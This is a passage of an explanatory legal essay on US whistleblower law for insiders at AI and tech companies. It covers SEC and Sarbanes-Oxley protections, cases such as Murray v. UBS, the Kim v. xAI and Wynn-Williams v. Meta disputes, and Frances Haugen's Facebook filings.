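Even an employee who writes to the SEC first may not be protected. Section 21F covers dismissals for giving information to the SEC, helping its investigations, or making disclosures that certain other laws require or protect. Suppose Ruth sends the SEC an anonymous tip, complains to her manager a week later, and loses her job over the complaint. At a listed company, Section 806 protects the internal complaint, so Section 21F does too. At a private company, the complaint may have no such protection, and Ruth would then have to prove that the company fired her over the tip. Anonymity makes retaliation less likely, but it also makes it harder to prove because the company may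 not have known about the tip.

### What Section 806 adds

Section 806 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects an employee who reports to a supervisor, to anyone else at the company with authority to investigate misconduct, to a federal agency or to a member of Congress. It applies to listed companies and to subsidiaries whose results appear in a listed company's consolidated accounts. It also binds the company's officers and employees, so a manager who fires someone for reporting can be a defendant. OSHA, the Labor Department's workplace safety agency, publishes the full text in *Sarbanes Oxley Act (SOX)*.

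The employee must reasonably believe that she is reporting a violation of an SEC rule, a fraud on shareholders, or mail, wire, bank or securities fraud. Wire fraud is fraud by electronic communication, and its victims can be customers. An engineer who reports that her company lied to customers about a model's safety might therefore qualify for protection. But a court could decide that the law, which was written after Enron, covers only frauds that affect shareholders.

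Somers might have used Section 806, because Digital Realty was publicly listed. But employees must complain to the Labor Department within 180 days of the retaliation or of learning about it. Somers never filed that complaint, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Digital Realty Trust Inc. v. Somers*.

If the department has not made a final decision within another 180 days, and the employee didn't cause the delay in bad faith, she can take the case to federal court and ask for a jury. A winning employee gets her job back, her lost pay with interest, and compensation for other losses, including legal fees. Her back pay isn't doubled, but the law entitles her to everything needed to make her "whole", so she has a good argument for recovering equity she would have earned.

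Section 806 also voids any agreement, signed before a dispute arises, that would force the employee into private arbitration, but Section 21F does not. OpenAI's 2024 departure release required disputes to go to arbitration. A private AI company with a similar term in its employment contracts could try to keep a Section 21F claim out of open court, and the public might then never learn what the engineer had reported.

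### People who work for a contractor

AI companies often hire outside firms to test their models. In March 2014, the Supreme Court held 6–3 that Section 806 protects employees of a listed company's private contractors and subcontractors (SCOTUSblog, *Lawson v. FMR LLC*). The case involved employees of advisers to mutual funds. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Lawson v. FMR* (2014) explains that these employees are often the only firsthand witnesses to fraud at a fund, so the law would not have applied to mutual funds if the Court had read it more narrowly.

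In *Lawson*, the Court addressed the worry that its ruling would let anyone who cleans a listed company's offices bring a securities case. It noted that the Labor Department had read the law broadly for almost a decade, and that FMR couldn't name one contractor's employee who had used the law for a complaint unrelated to shareholder fraud. The Court also mentioned possible limits without adopting them. Morgan Lewis' *SOX Protections for Employees of Public Companies’ Contractors and Subcontractors* (2014) describes one, which would count a firm as a contractor only if its contract ran for a significant period. Another would protect only whistleblowing about the contractor's work for the listed company.

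A tester who examines a publicly traded developer's models for a year and reports that the developer is hiding the results from investors should satisfy both limits, but one who works for only a weekend might not. The table assumes that each person reports a suspected fraud on investors and loses their job because of it.

| Person | Tells only a manager | Writes to the SEC first |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth, at a private AI company | No claim under either law | Section 21F |
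| An engineer at a listed AI company | Section 806 | Both laws |
| A tester employed by a listed AI company's contractor | Section 806, subject to the limits *Lawson* left open | Section 21F, and perhaps Section 806 |

Both laws concern employment, so a self-employed tester who loses a contract may have no claim at all.

If Ruth's employer supplies models to a listed software company, she could try to rely on *Lawson*, arguing that her employer is that company's contractor and that Section 806 therefore protects her internal complaint. She would probably lose if a court adopted the second limit, because she complained about what her employer told its own investors, not about its work for the customer.

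### When protection begins in a share offering

Section 806 applies once a company has registered a class of its securities under section 12 of the Securities Exchange Act, as it must to list shares on an exchange, or has to file regular reports under section 15(d). The reporting duty under section 15(d) begins when the registration statement for a public offering takes effect. A company that has filed the statement, publicly or confidentially, but is still waiting for it to take effect would not ordinarily meet either test.

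Anthropic filed to go public on 26 October 2026 and listed on 19 November. Suppose Ruth's company followed the same timetable, and on 27 October she told her manager that the filing exaggerated the model's security. She would have no claim under either law if he fired her the next day, but she could bring a Section 806 complaint if he fired her on 20 November. This gap matters because a company preparing to list makes some of the most important statements to investors in its history, and its engineers are among the few people who can check the technical ones.

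Section 806 forbids a company with registered securities to punish an employee for her report, and its wording doesn't require the report to come after registration. Ruth could therefore argue that it covers a dismissal in late November for a complaint she made in October. A company that wanted to dismiss an engineer who had complained would have a reason to do it before the listing.

OpenAI's confidential filing of June 2026 has not brought its staff under Section 806, so they remain in Ruth's position while the company stays private. SpaceX, the rocket company that bought Elon Musk's AI developer xAI in February 2026, planned to go public on 12 June. The Daily Journal's *Former xAI engineer alleges retaliation over AI safety warnings* (2026) expected the offering to raise about $75 billion. Once such an offering takes effect, Section 806 covers the parent's staff. It also covers xAI's staff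 if SpaceX includes xAI's results in its consolidated accounts, even though xAI itself has no listed shares.

A company that goes public must also follow more SEC rules, including those on its regular reports, so an insider has more possible violations to report.

### What an employee has to prove

Trevor Murray wrote research on mortgage-backed securities for UBS, and SEC rules required him to certify that the research was independent. In December 2011 and January 2012, he told his supervisor that traders were pressing him to slant it. UBS fired him within a month of the second complaint, although he had recently received a strong performance review. He sued under Section 806, and a jury awarded him $903,300.

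An appeals court threw out the verdict because the jury did not have to find that UBS acted with "retaliatory intent". In February 2024 the Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision (Justia's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2024)). It held that an employee doesn't have to show that her employer bore her ill will.

Under Section 806, the employee first has to show that her whistleblowing was more likely than not a contributing factor in her dismissal, meaning that it helped cause the dismissal, even if other reasons mattered more. The company can then escape liability only with clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired her anyway. Congress chose this arrangement to favour employees, because they have to guess at reasons that the company knows.

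Murray still lost his verdict. In *Murray v. UBS Sec., LLC* (2025), the Second Circuit ruled 2–1 that the trial judge had wrongly told jurors that a contributing factor was anything that "tended to affect in any way" the decision to fire him. The majority held that whistleblowing must actually help cause a dismissal to count as a contributing factor. It gave the example of a company that consults a lawyer before firing a whistleblower. The whistleblowing has affected how the company reached its decision, but may not have helped cause the decision itself.

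Judge Myrna Pérez, dissenting, thought no reasonable juror would have misunderstood the instruction. The jurors had sent the trial judge a note asking whose part in the decision counted, and Pérez took this as a sign that they were asking why UBS had fired Murray. Her reading of the note is persuasive. The majority replied that the trial judge had called the case one of the closest she had seen, so a small error could have changed the result. The ruling also cancelled a $1.77 million award for Murray's legal bills, according to Insurance Journal (2025).

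On 24 November 2025, the Supreme Court declined to hear the case again (SCOTUSblog's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC*). In March 2026, the bank's lawyers told a judge that the two sides had agreed in principle to settle (Bloomberg Law's *UBS Settles With Ex-Strategist Who Claimed to Be Whistleblower*, 2026). Reaching a settlement took 14 years, even though Murray had won before a jury and 9–0 at the Supreme Court.

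The 2025 ruling corrected a jury instruction and did not exclude any kind of evidence. According to ABA Banking Journal (2025), Murray argued that it stops employees from relying on evidence that their employer knew of a report and fired them soon afterwards, which overstates its effect. However, the court contrasted Section 806 with the law for federal employees, under which knowledge and close timing can be enough on their own, so an employee in New York would be unwise to rely on those two facts alone.

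The ruling binds federal trial courts only in New York, Connecticut and Vermont. Murray told the Supreme Court in *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2025) that eight other appeals courts use the easier definition. One is the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, where many AI researchers work. But the Ninth Circuit used that definition in a railway worker's case, and the Second Circuit noted that only three of the decisions Murray cited concerned Section 806.

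Section 21F forbids retaliation "because of" a protected act but doesn't set out this two-step test, so an employee may have to prove that the company wouldn't have fired her otherwise. An engineer at a listed company who has written to the SEC may therefore recover more money under Section 21F but have an easier case to win under Section 806. She can use both if she meets the 180-day deadline.

### The engineer who sued xAI

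Devin Kim joined xAI in April 2024, when it had about thirty employees. He says he spent much of the next year and a half warning its leaders that Grok, the company's chatbot, could help people make bombs and biological weapons and treated racial groups differently. His supervisor, the xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba, fired him on 15 September 2025. These allegations come from Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight's *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026), which Kim's lawyers filed in a California state court on 9 June 2026. Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) reported that xAI and SpaceX did not immediately respond to requests for comment.

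Kim's suit makes five claims, all under California law. Two rest on sections 1102.5 and 98.6 of the state's Labor Code, which protect employees who report suspected lawbreaking, including to a supervisor. The other three are for wrongful discharge, unfair competition and breach of the duty of good faith in his employment contract.

He makes no federal whistleblower claim. The complaint describes reports to colleagues, executives and the company's legal department, but none to the SEC, so *Digital Realty* would defeat a claim under Section 21F. Section 806 would ordinarily not have covered xAI, which was private when it fired him, and a later listing by SpaceX would not change that. Section 806's 180-day filing deadline would also have passed in March 2026, almost three months before he sued. He believed xAI was misleading consumers about how safe and unbiased Grok was, but he did not accuse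 it of deceiving investors.

California's general law is more useful to Kim, but he still has to connect his warnings to lawbreaking. He cites a federal ban on distributing weapons instructions, state consumer protection laws and a California provision on discrimination and other dangers in AI. xAI could reply that it didn't know which users meant to build a weapon, and that the passage Kim quotes from the AI provision states a policy and doesn't impose a duty on companies. Kim only has to prove that he had reasonable cause to believe xAI broke one of these laws, not that it did.

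Kim says he briefed Musk on the bias project on Friday 12 September and planned to present it to the company's leaders the following week. He says Ba fired him on the Monday, telling him the project was "not working out". According to Kim, Dan Hendrycks, xAI's safety adviser, joined the meeting by phone and objected, then told him later that night that Ba kept changing his explanation for the firing. If Hendrycks says the same under oath, a jury may conclude that Ba was hiding his real reason.

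xAI's lawyers can find some help in the complaint too. Kim says he had been raising safety concerns since December 2024, so Ba had put up with them for nine months. He also says that Musk wanted proper safety testing, which makes it harder to portray the firing as company policy. And he alleges that xAI fired him partly to stop his equity from vesting. That would be a bad motive, but it has nothing to do with whistleblowing. Two motives can operate at once, and Kim's task is to show that his reports were one of them.

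### The dismissal of an OpenAI safety executive

In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. The company said her departure was unrelated to those objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee. She denies the accusation. Sayidali and colleagues, who recount the dispute, write that almost no one can prove the firing was retaliation.

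She probably has no claim under federal securities law. OpenAI is private, no public information suggests that she had written to the SEC, and objecting to a risky product isn't the same as reporting securities fraud.

If the same dispute arose at a listed company, and the executive had complained that the company was misleading investors about child safety, the two-step test in Section 806 would matter a great deal. She would have to show that her complaint contributed to her firing. The company would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired her for discrimination anyway. The company's files would hold almost all of the useful evidence, such as when the male employee complained, how the company had handled similar complaints, and whether the people who decided to fire her knew of her objections.

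Being fired soon after raising a concern is also weaker evidence of retaliation for safety staff than for most employees. Murray reported misconduct twice in two months, and UBS fired him soon afterwards. A safety executive may raise objections every week as part of her job, so almost any dismissal, fair or unfair, will come shortly after one. She needs more specific evidence, such as an email complaining about her warnings, or a colleague who kept his job after making the mistake she was supposedly fired for.

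## What may an insider disclose, to whom, and with which documents?

An insider at an AI company can tell the SEC almost anything about a suspected securities violation, whatever her contracts say. She can tell the public much less, because Rule 21F-17 does not protect a memoir, an interview or a social media post. Other laws govern what she can say to another agency, Congress or the company's board.

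### Six possible recipients

A company can respond to a disclosure by suing for breach of contract, suing over a trade secret (valuable information that a business takes care to keep secret), or firing the insider if she still works there. A law that rules out one response may leave the others open. The table deals only with contracts. It assumes that the NDA and the non-disparagement clause are otherwise valid, and that the insider reasonably suspects lawbreaking.

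| Recipient | Does the NDA still bind? | Does the non-disparagement clause still bind? | Main source of law |
|---|---|---|---|
| The SEC | No, except for confidential legal advice | No | Rule 21F-17 |
| Another agency | Usually not | Usually not | Section 806, state whistleblower law, public policy |
| Congress | Not against a subpoena; less clear for an informal talk | The same | Section 806 at listed companies, public policy |
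| The company's board | Rarely, for current staff | Depends on the wording | The contract itself |
| A journalist | Yes, with exceptions | Yes, with exceptions | Contract law, labour law, state limits |
| The public | Yes, with exceptions | Yes, with exceptions | The same |

Rule 21F-17 would not protect Ruth if she took the failed security test to the FBI or a state attorney general, but other law might. Courts generally refuse to enforce contracts that conceal crimes. Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, which Devin Kim is using against xAI, forbids employers to adopt policies that bar staff from telling a government agency about conduct they reasonably believe is unlawful. At a listed company, no contract can waive Section 806's protection for reports of fraud to federal agencies or Congress. These protections all depend on suspected lawbreaking, so an NDA may still bind an engineer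 who tells an official about a danger that breaks no law.

An insider at a private company who wants to speak to Congress is safest if a committee subpoenas her, because a private contract doesn't excuse a witness from answering. Speaking privately with a senator's aide is riskier.

Directors are part of the company, so an employee who writes to them usually isn't disclosing anything to an outsider. She may still break company rules if she sends them files she had no permission to open. A former employee has less freedom, since a promise not to criticise the company to "any person" could cover what she tells its directors.

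A journalist has a constitutional right to publish much leaked material, but that right doesn't protect the source from her former employer. Section 806 doesn't protect her either. In *Tides v. Boeing* (2011), the Ninth Circuit ruled against two auditors Boeing had fired for talking to a Seattle newspaper, because the statute protects disclosures only to the recipients it lists, and the press isn't among them. An insider who talks to a reporter first can also lose her SEC award, as John Doe did.

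The same restrictions apply when an insider addresses the public directly. Section 806's list also omits outside safety organisations, so an engineer who gives confidential test results to one takes much the same legal risk as an engineer who gives them to a newspaper.

### The trade-secret immunity

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets companies sue in federal court over stolen trade secrets. It also added an immunity for whistleblowers, now section 1833(b) of title 18 of the U.S. Code (2023). Nobody can be held liable under federal or state trade-secret law for disclosing a secret in confidence to a lawyer or a federal, state or local official, if they do so "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law" (PolicyRisk's *Title 18, §1833*). The immunity also covers disclosures in court filings made under seal, which are kept out of the public record.

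Employers must mention the immunity in any contract that governs confidential information, or refer there to a company policy on reporting suspected violations. According to PolicyRisk's summary, a company that leaves out the notice can't recover extra damages or legal fees from that employee. The extra damages for deliberate theft can be up to twice the actual loss, so on a $1 million loss the omission could save the employee $2 million. The omission wouldn't void the NDA. The duty applies to contracts signed or updated since the law took effect in May 2016, and covers contractors and consultants, including the outside firms that test AI models.

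The immunity applies only to liability under trade-secret law, so a company may still try to sue for breach of contract. It also does not protect someone who discloses a danger that involves no violation of law.

The immunity also doesn't always end a lawsuit early. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), an insurance company sued an employee who had taken documents and given them to his lawyer. The employee invoked the immunity, but a federal judge in Massachusetts refused to dismiss the case because it wasn't yet clear what he had taken or whether he would use it only to report a violation. Someone in his position may have to pay for months of litigation before a court decides whether the immunity applies.

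### Model weights, test results and messages

Model weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how an AI model behaves. Anyone who has them can run the model without the company's safeguards. They are the clearest trade secret an AI company owns, and Ruth doesn't need them to show that her employer lied about a test. If she gave the SEC a copy in confidence, the immunity might cover the disclosure, but it would not excuse bypassing access controls to get the copy.

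The test results are central to Ruth's case because they show what the company knew when it told investors that the model had passed. They may also be a trade secret, so she may need the immunity and should send them only to the government or her lawyer.

Internal messages often provide the best evidence of what executives knew, and Frances Haugen's disclosures about Facebook relied heavily on internal documents. A message in which a manager admits misleading investors has no obvious commercial value to a rival, so it probably isn't a trade secret, though Ruth's NDA would still cover it. She should also check whether a message contains legal advice, because Rule 21F-17's exception may apply to it.

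AI companies have good reasons for much of this secrecy. Rivals and foreign governments want the companies' model weights. A detailed account of a failed security test could help criminals repeat the attack, and internal files may contain customers' private conversations with a chatbot. Staff may also write more frankly about a model's faults if they don't expect the press to publish what they write.

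These arguments support an NDA with an exception for reports to government. They are weaker as reasons to keep information from the SEC, which normally handles tips confidentially. They give almost no support to a non-disparagement clause, because a former employee who criticises her company using public facts reveals no secrets.

### Copying the company's files

An employee's right to talk to the SEC doesn't give her an unlimited right to copy documents. Judges usually look at whether the files are relevant to the suspected violation, how many she took, and how she obtained them.

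In *JDS Uniphase v. Jennings* (2007), Jennings had kept his former employer's proprietary documents and used them in a whistleblower complaint under Section 806. A federal judge in Virginia ruled that he had broken his confidentiality agreement and that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act didn't give him the right to take documents. The decision predates both Rule 21F-17 and the trade-secret immunity, so it is weak authority against someone who sends the SEC a few relevant pages today.

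In *Cafasso v. General Dynamics C4 Systems* (2011), the main problem was how much the employee copied. Mary Cafasso took about eleven gigabytes of company data shortly before her job ended, and later brought a fraud case on the government's behalf. The Ninth Circuit upheld the company's contract claim against her. It left open whether public policy might excuse some copying, but said an employee would have to explain why she reasonably needed the particular documents she took.

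Matthew Erhart, an internal auditor at BofI, an online bank in San Diego, reported suspected misconduct to federal regulators and sued the bank for retaliation. BofI sued him for taking confidential files, and complained that he had emailed one to his mother. Erhart said he took the files to preserve evidence of the wrongdoing he had reported. In *Erhart v. BofI* (2017), the judge refused to throw out his whistleblower defences before trial. A jury awarded him $1.5 million in 2022.

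Erhart had a further advantage over many AI researchers, because auditors need access to sensitive files to do their jobs. Ruth worked on the security test, so she could similarly argue that she needed its results for her job, but she couldn't say the same of the finance team's emails. If she searched a colleague's folders or downloaded a whole shared drive, the company could shift the case's focus to her honesty. She could avoid much of this risk by telling the SEC which documents exist and where the company keeps them, since the agency can then subpoena them.

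### Sarah Wynn-Williams and Meta

Sarah Wynn-Williams worked on public policy at Facebook, now Meta, from 2011 until it fired her in August 2017. She signed a severance agreement two weeks later. Meta says she accepted $780,000 and agreed to arbitrate disputes, according to Law360's *Facebook Whistleblower Fights For Right To Promote Memoir*. She says she had no real choice because she needed the health insurance and Meta still owed her more than $300,000 in work expenses. She had also lost 13,167 unvested stock units, which her *Complaint* (2026) values at about $8 million today.

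Under the agreement, she could not make "disparaging, critical or otherwise detrimental comments to any person or entity" about Meta, its managers or its products. It allowed good-faith opinions in her later work, as long as they weren't disparaging. Another term, which resembled OpenAI's award waiver, barred her from recovering money from a claim that a government agency brought on her behalf. It is probably too late for the SEC to seek a penalty over a contract signed in 2017.

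In April 2024 she filed a whistleblower complaint with the SEC, according to her lawyers at Selendy Gay in their *Motion to Vacate Interim Arbitration Award and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026). Rule 21F-17 protected that contact, even though the severance agreement's ban on criticism had no exception for the SEC.

She had no such protection when she published her memoir, *Careless People*, in March 2025. It accuses Meta's executives of sexual harassment and of courting the Chinese government. Meta told the public broadcaster KQED that the book contained "false accusations" and that the company had fired her for poor performance and toxic behaviour. Meta asked for an emergency ruling from an arbitrator, a private decision-maker who takes the place of a judge. Wynn-Williams missed the hearing and says Meta had notified her only at an old email address.

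On 12 March the arbitrator, Nicholas Gowen, ordered her to stop promoting the book and criticising Meta. He thought Meta was likely to win its contract claim and would suffer "immediate and irreparable loss" without the order, Insurance Journal reported. Her publisher had never signed the severance agreement, and the book became a bestseller.

Gowen didn't have to decide whether the book was true, because a true statement can still break a promise not to criticise. Senator Josh Hawley objected in a letter to Meta that the order restrains her "even if what she says is true" (Senator Hawley's office, *Hawley Demands Accountability from Meta for Retaliatory Lawfare Treatment of Whistleblower*).

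It was less clear whether Wynn-Williams could speak to legislators than whether she could speak to the SEC or the public. She told CNN that Meta was blocking her from speaking to Congress, as Duffy reported that month. On 31 March, Gowen refused to lift his order and suggested that it ruled out "informal discussions with legislators", because they might repeat her allegations in public. Nine days later she testified before a Senate subcommittee about Meta's dealings with China. Her British publisher says the order has kept her from engaging with the UK Parliament at all (Pan Macmillan's *Careless People author Sarah Wynn Williams sues Meta*).

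Under Gowen's reasoning, an insider could answer a committee's questions in public but could not tell its staff beforehand what to ask. That reasoning is also hard to reconcile with the purpose of whistleblower laws, because a legislator who can't repeat an allegation can do little about it.

Fortune (2026) reported that Meta wants $50,000 for each breach of the severance agreement. Meta has separately sought $1,500 for each alleged violation of the order at a series of public events. In May 2026, Wynn-Williams sat silently on a panel at the Hay Festival in Wales because she feared that anything she said would add to the penalties. Meta still asked for further penalties, arguing that the publicity had increased sales of her book.

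On 25 June she asked a federal court in California to cancel the order and halt the arbitration. Selendy Gay argue that an arbitrator can grant only what a court could, and that the First Amendment would stop a court from banning so much speech in advance. They also rely on a 2022 law that lets people with sexual harassment claims avoid arbitration clauses they signed before the dispute arose.

Meta's best reply is that people can agree to limit what they say, and that she accepted money to do so. Her objection to the order's breadth is stronger than her objection to any restriction, because the order omitted parts of the agreement's exception for her professional work. The two sides argued before the judge on 20 August 2026, and the arbitrator had scheduled a full hearing for October. It is unclear whether the judge or the arbitrator has since ruled.

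### Limits under labour law and in California

The National Labor Relations Act protects most private-sector employees when they act together over pay and working conditions, which can include talking to the press. Wynn-Williams's lawyers cite a July 2024 ruling at the National Labor Relations Board against a non-disparagement clause in another Meta separation agreement that was less restrictive than hers.

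The act excludes supervisors, which may explain why her *Complaint* stresses that she couldn't hire staff or approve budgets on her own judgement. Many AI engineers manage nobody, so the act would cover them, but they would have to connect their criticism to their working conditions. In 1953 the Supreme Court allowed a broadcaster to fire technicians who had handed out leaflets that attacked its programmes but didn't mention their labour dispute. An engineer who warned only that a chatbot could help terrorists would risk the same result.

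California's Silenced No More Act, in force since January 2022, goes further by forbidding separation agreements that prevent people from disclosing "information about unlawful acts in the workplace". These acts include harassment, discrimination and other conduct an employee reasonably believes is unlawful. Employers may still protect trade secrets and other confidential information that doesn't involve such acts.

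Wynn-Williams signed her agreement more than four years before the act took effect. She therefore points to Meta's 2022 statement to shareholders that it didn't require staff to sign non-disparagement clauses that would stop them from discussing workplace conduct. Her lawyers note that the statement made no exception for former employees or old contracts. But it described Meta's practice at the time, and a judge may not read it as a promise to release people who had already signed.

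OpenAI's 2024 departure agreements came after the act, so former staff in California have a more direct argument against them. If Ruth worked there, she could argue that misleading investors was an unlawful act in the workplace and that her departure agreement couldn't stop her from telling a newspaper about it. Her employer would reply that the act mainly covers how companies treat their workers, and that the test results were confidential. Relying on the act before a court had settled the point would be risky, but she could send the same results to the SEC without having to win that argument.

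## What did the Facebook filings show about exposing a firm's knowledge of risk?

In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former data scientist at Facebook (now Meta), told the SEC that the company had misled investors about harm to its users, citing the company's own research. The SEC has announced no case in response, but shareholders and state governments have sued. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion to settle the states' claims. Two years before Haugen, another whistleblower had made a similar argument to the SEC without internal documents.

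### The 2019 petition

In January 2019 an anonymous whistleblower petitioned the SEC, alleging that Facebook had deceived investors about how well it removed terrorist content. The petition included a five-month study of more than 3,000 users who had expressed support for terrorist organisations, according to the National Whistleblower Center's *Whistleblower Petition Alleges that Facebook is Deceiving Shareholders and the Public* (2019). During the study, Facebook removed less than 30% of the profiles of people who identified themselves as friends of selected terrorist groups. It removed 38% of the profiles that also displayed those groups' symbols, according to the Center's *Stop Terror and Hate Content on Facebook*.

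The whistleblower also found that Facebook's software automatically generated extremist material. WHYY's *Facebook auto-generates videos celebrating extremist images* describes one such video that opened with a photo of jihadist flags and ended with a thank-you from Facebook. Fox Business' *Facebook inadvertently creates videos for Islamic extremists* reports that a supplement that September identified almost 200 automatically generated pages that referred directly to Islamic State. Facebook said it had robust systems for removing extremist content.

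This evidence showed what Facebook had left online, but not what its executives knew when they reassured investors. The company could answer that its systems had missed some profiles among billions, but that became harder to believe after the petition pointed out the pages. The whistleblower's lawyers sent the SEC a fourth supplement in June 2020 and asked the agency to keep it confidential (National Whistleblower Center, 2020). No public SEC case followed, and the Tech Transparency Project, a research group, later found that Facebook was still generating pages for white supremacist groups, Whistleblower Network News reported.

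### What Haugen copied, and who received it

Haugen had evidence that the petition lacked. Before she left Facebook in May 2021, she secretly copied tens of thousands of internal documents, according to CBS News' *Whistleblower's SEC complaint*. Whistleblower Aid, a nonprofit that represents whistleblowers, used them to file at least eight complaints with the SEC. Each accused Facebook of misleading investors about a different subject, such as teenagers' health, human trafficking, hate speech or the size of the audience it sold to advertisers. Two more complaints followed in February 2022, on misinformation about climate change and COVID-19.

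Haugen also gave documents to Congress and the *Wall Street Journal*, which began publishing its "Facebook Files" on 13 September 2021. Cullen recounts in *Like. Share. Repost. Harm?* that she revealed her identity on CBS's *60 Minutes* on 3 October and testified to a Senate committee two days later. CBS obtained the SEC complaints from a source in Congress and published them.

The SEC would not tell CBS whether it was investigating. If Haugen had sent her documents only to the agency, the public might never have seen them. This secrecy protects whistleblowers from their employers, and it protects companies from accusations that turn out to be wrong. A whistleblower can still publish her own complaint, and the SEC can pass a tip to prosecutors and state attorneys general. But none of this guarantees that the people exposed to a danger will hear about it.

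Haugen took a legal risk by giving files to a newspaper as well as to the SEC. Her lawyer, John Tye, told CBS that the Dodd-Frank Act protected her from lawsuits, but that protection is much less certain for what she gave the newspaper than for what she gave the SEC. Meta later took Sarah Wynn-Williams to arbitration over her memoir.

### Instagram and teenage girls

In March 2021 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, told Congress that he did not believe the company's platforms harmed children. Haugen's lawyers contrasted this with internal research in which 13.5% of teenage girls on Instagram said the app made thoughts of suicide and self-injury worse, and 17% said it made eating problems such as anorexia worse. The researchers had also written, "We make body image issues worse for 1 in 3 teen girls."

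The complaint gives three reasons why investors would care, according to Just Security's *SEC Complaints*. Parents and teenagers who knew about the harm might use the apps less, which would reduce advertising revenue. Regulators might impose costly restrictions. Some people would refuse to own the shares for ethical reasons. The ethical argument is the weakest, because somebody objects to almost anything a large company does, and a company can't disclose every fact that might offend a shareholder. Haugen's lawyers still used it again in the 2022 complaints, writing that some investors would avoid a company that handled misinformation badly and misled people about it (Gizmodo).

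*Case Study on Online Youth Harms* (2023), a draft paper from Harvard's Shorenstein Center, describes each of the 19 studies in the documents behind the complaint. Four of them are fairly representative of the evidence.

| Internal study | Method | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Hard Life Moments, 2019 | Survey of 22,410 users in six countries, aged 13 and over | Instagram makes body issues worse for 1 in 3 teenage girls |
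| Teen Mental Health Deep Dive, 2019 | 40 focus groups in Los Angeles and London; online survey of 2,503 people | Most teenagers said Instagram was good for their mental health, but those unhappy with their lives fared worse |
| Appearance-based social comparison, 2021 | Survey of 50,590 people in ten countries | 37% of teenage girls often or always saw posts that made them feel worse about their bodies or looks |
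| Project Daisy, 2019 | Six-week experiments that hid the number of likes on other people's posts | Users cared less about likes; Instagram's revenue fell by about 1% |

Instagram replied that Haugen had mischaracterised the research. A spokesperson told CBS that on 11 of 12 well-being issues, teenage girls who struggled with the issue said Instagram made it better rather than worse. BusinessLIVE's *Facebook struggling to attract younger users, documents show* (2021) reports that Facebook also called the documents a "curated selection" that could not support fair conclusions about the company.

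The reply has some merit. It refers to girls who already struggled with an issue, and if the one-in-three figure also covers only them, the share of all teenage girls is smaller. For example, if 45% of girls had trouble with body image and a third of those said Instagram made it worse, that would be 15% of all girls. But an average can hide serious harm. A parent would want to know if Instagram made a large minority of unhappy girls more inclined to hurt themselves, even if it comforted most of them.

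Most of the studies can't show that Instagram caused the harm, because they relied on what people thought the app did to them, and people often misjudge the causes of their own moods. A girl who already feels bad about her body may spend more time looking at models on Instagram, so the unhappiness could come before the use. The surveys had no comparison group of similar girls who stayed off the app. The Harvard paper also cites studies by outside researchers, including some at Oxford and Stanford, that found little evidence linking social media use to poor mental health.

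Project Daisy is better evidence of cause and effect because Facebook compared people whose app hid like counts with people who saw the old version. Hiding the counts reduced negative social comparison, or how often people felt worse after comparing themselves with others, by 2%. This small effect came from one small design change, so it doesn't measure how much harm the whole app does.

In the experiment, the change also reduced Instagram's revenue by 1.0%, give or take 0.9 percentage points. Facebook's researchers tentatively recommended launching the feature on Instagram in March 2020, but the company released it 14 months later and left it off by default. The revenue result may be more informative to an investor than the surveys, because it suggests that making the app easier on teenagers could cost money.

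Haugen's lawyers didn't need to prove that Instagram harms girls to show that Facebook had misled investors. Zuckerberg could honestly have believed that his apps were harmless, since the surveys don't settle the question. A statement about what the research found is easier to check. In 2021 Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, said that findings on teenage girls' mental health pointed in both directions and that the effects were "quite small". An investor can check whether he summarized the company's reports fairly, even if the reports were wrong about the girls.

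### The audience sold to advertisers

A complaint about the size of Facebook's audience got less public attention, but at least one former SEC lawyer thought it was the strongest. Facebook earned nearly all its revenue from advertising, so its share price depended on how many people advertisers expected to reach.

Facebook told investors that duplicate accounts made up about 11% of its monthly active users at the end of 2020, and warned that they were hard to measure. According to an internal presentation from spring 2021, at least 32% and perhaps as many as 56% of roughly 5,000 recent sign-ups were by existing users. Facebook often had more American users in their twenties than there were Americans of that age, according to a memo from May 2021.

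These figures don't directly contradict each other, because 11% describes all accounts and the higher range describes only new ones. The difference matters most for measuring growth. Suppose a network has 100 million accounts, of which 11 million are duplicates, and adds 10 million more, half of them duplicates. It can report 10% growth, but the number of people has risen from 89 million to 94 million, which is less than 6%.

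Haugen also alleged that Facebook was losing the young users advertisers wanted most. A March 2021 report for its chief product officer found that American teenagers were spending 16% less time on Facebook than a year earlier, and young adults 5% less (Wagner and McLaughlin, 2021).

Duplicate accounts affected advertisers most directly in "reach and frequency" campaigns, where they pay to reach a certain number of people a certain number of times. One employee worried about a campaign aimed at a million accounts that promised to reach 90% of them. If Facebook delivered the advertisement to 900,000 accounts that belonged to 800,000 people, it would appear to have kept its promise but would have reached 100,000 fewer people than promised. Another internal analysis estimated that counting people properly would shrink the audience of most broadly targeted campaigns by 5% to 8%.

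Marketing Brew (2021) quoted Haugen's lawyers as concluding that "Facebook overcharged advertisers on a vast scale". The alleged harm to investors was that part of Facebook's revenue came from charges it might have to refund, and that its reported growth exaggerated its prospects. Facebook replied that it had adequately disclosed the facts about its growth. Its warning about duplicate accounts supports that defence on the total number of users, but doesn't address the complaint that advertisers paid to reach people who didn't exist.

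In December 2021, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the SEC and the Justice Department to investigate Facebook. Warren (2021) cited Haugen but relied mainly on a lawsuit that advertisers had filed in 2018 over "Potential Reach", Facebook's estimate of how many people could see an advertisement. In that case, the product manager responsible for the estimate had described some of the revenue as money "we should have never made". Much of the evidence about Facebook's audience would therefore have become public without Haugen.

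### Silence from the SEC

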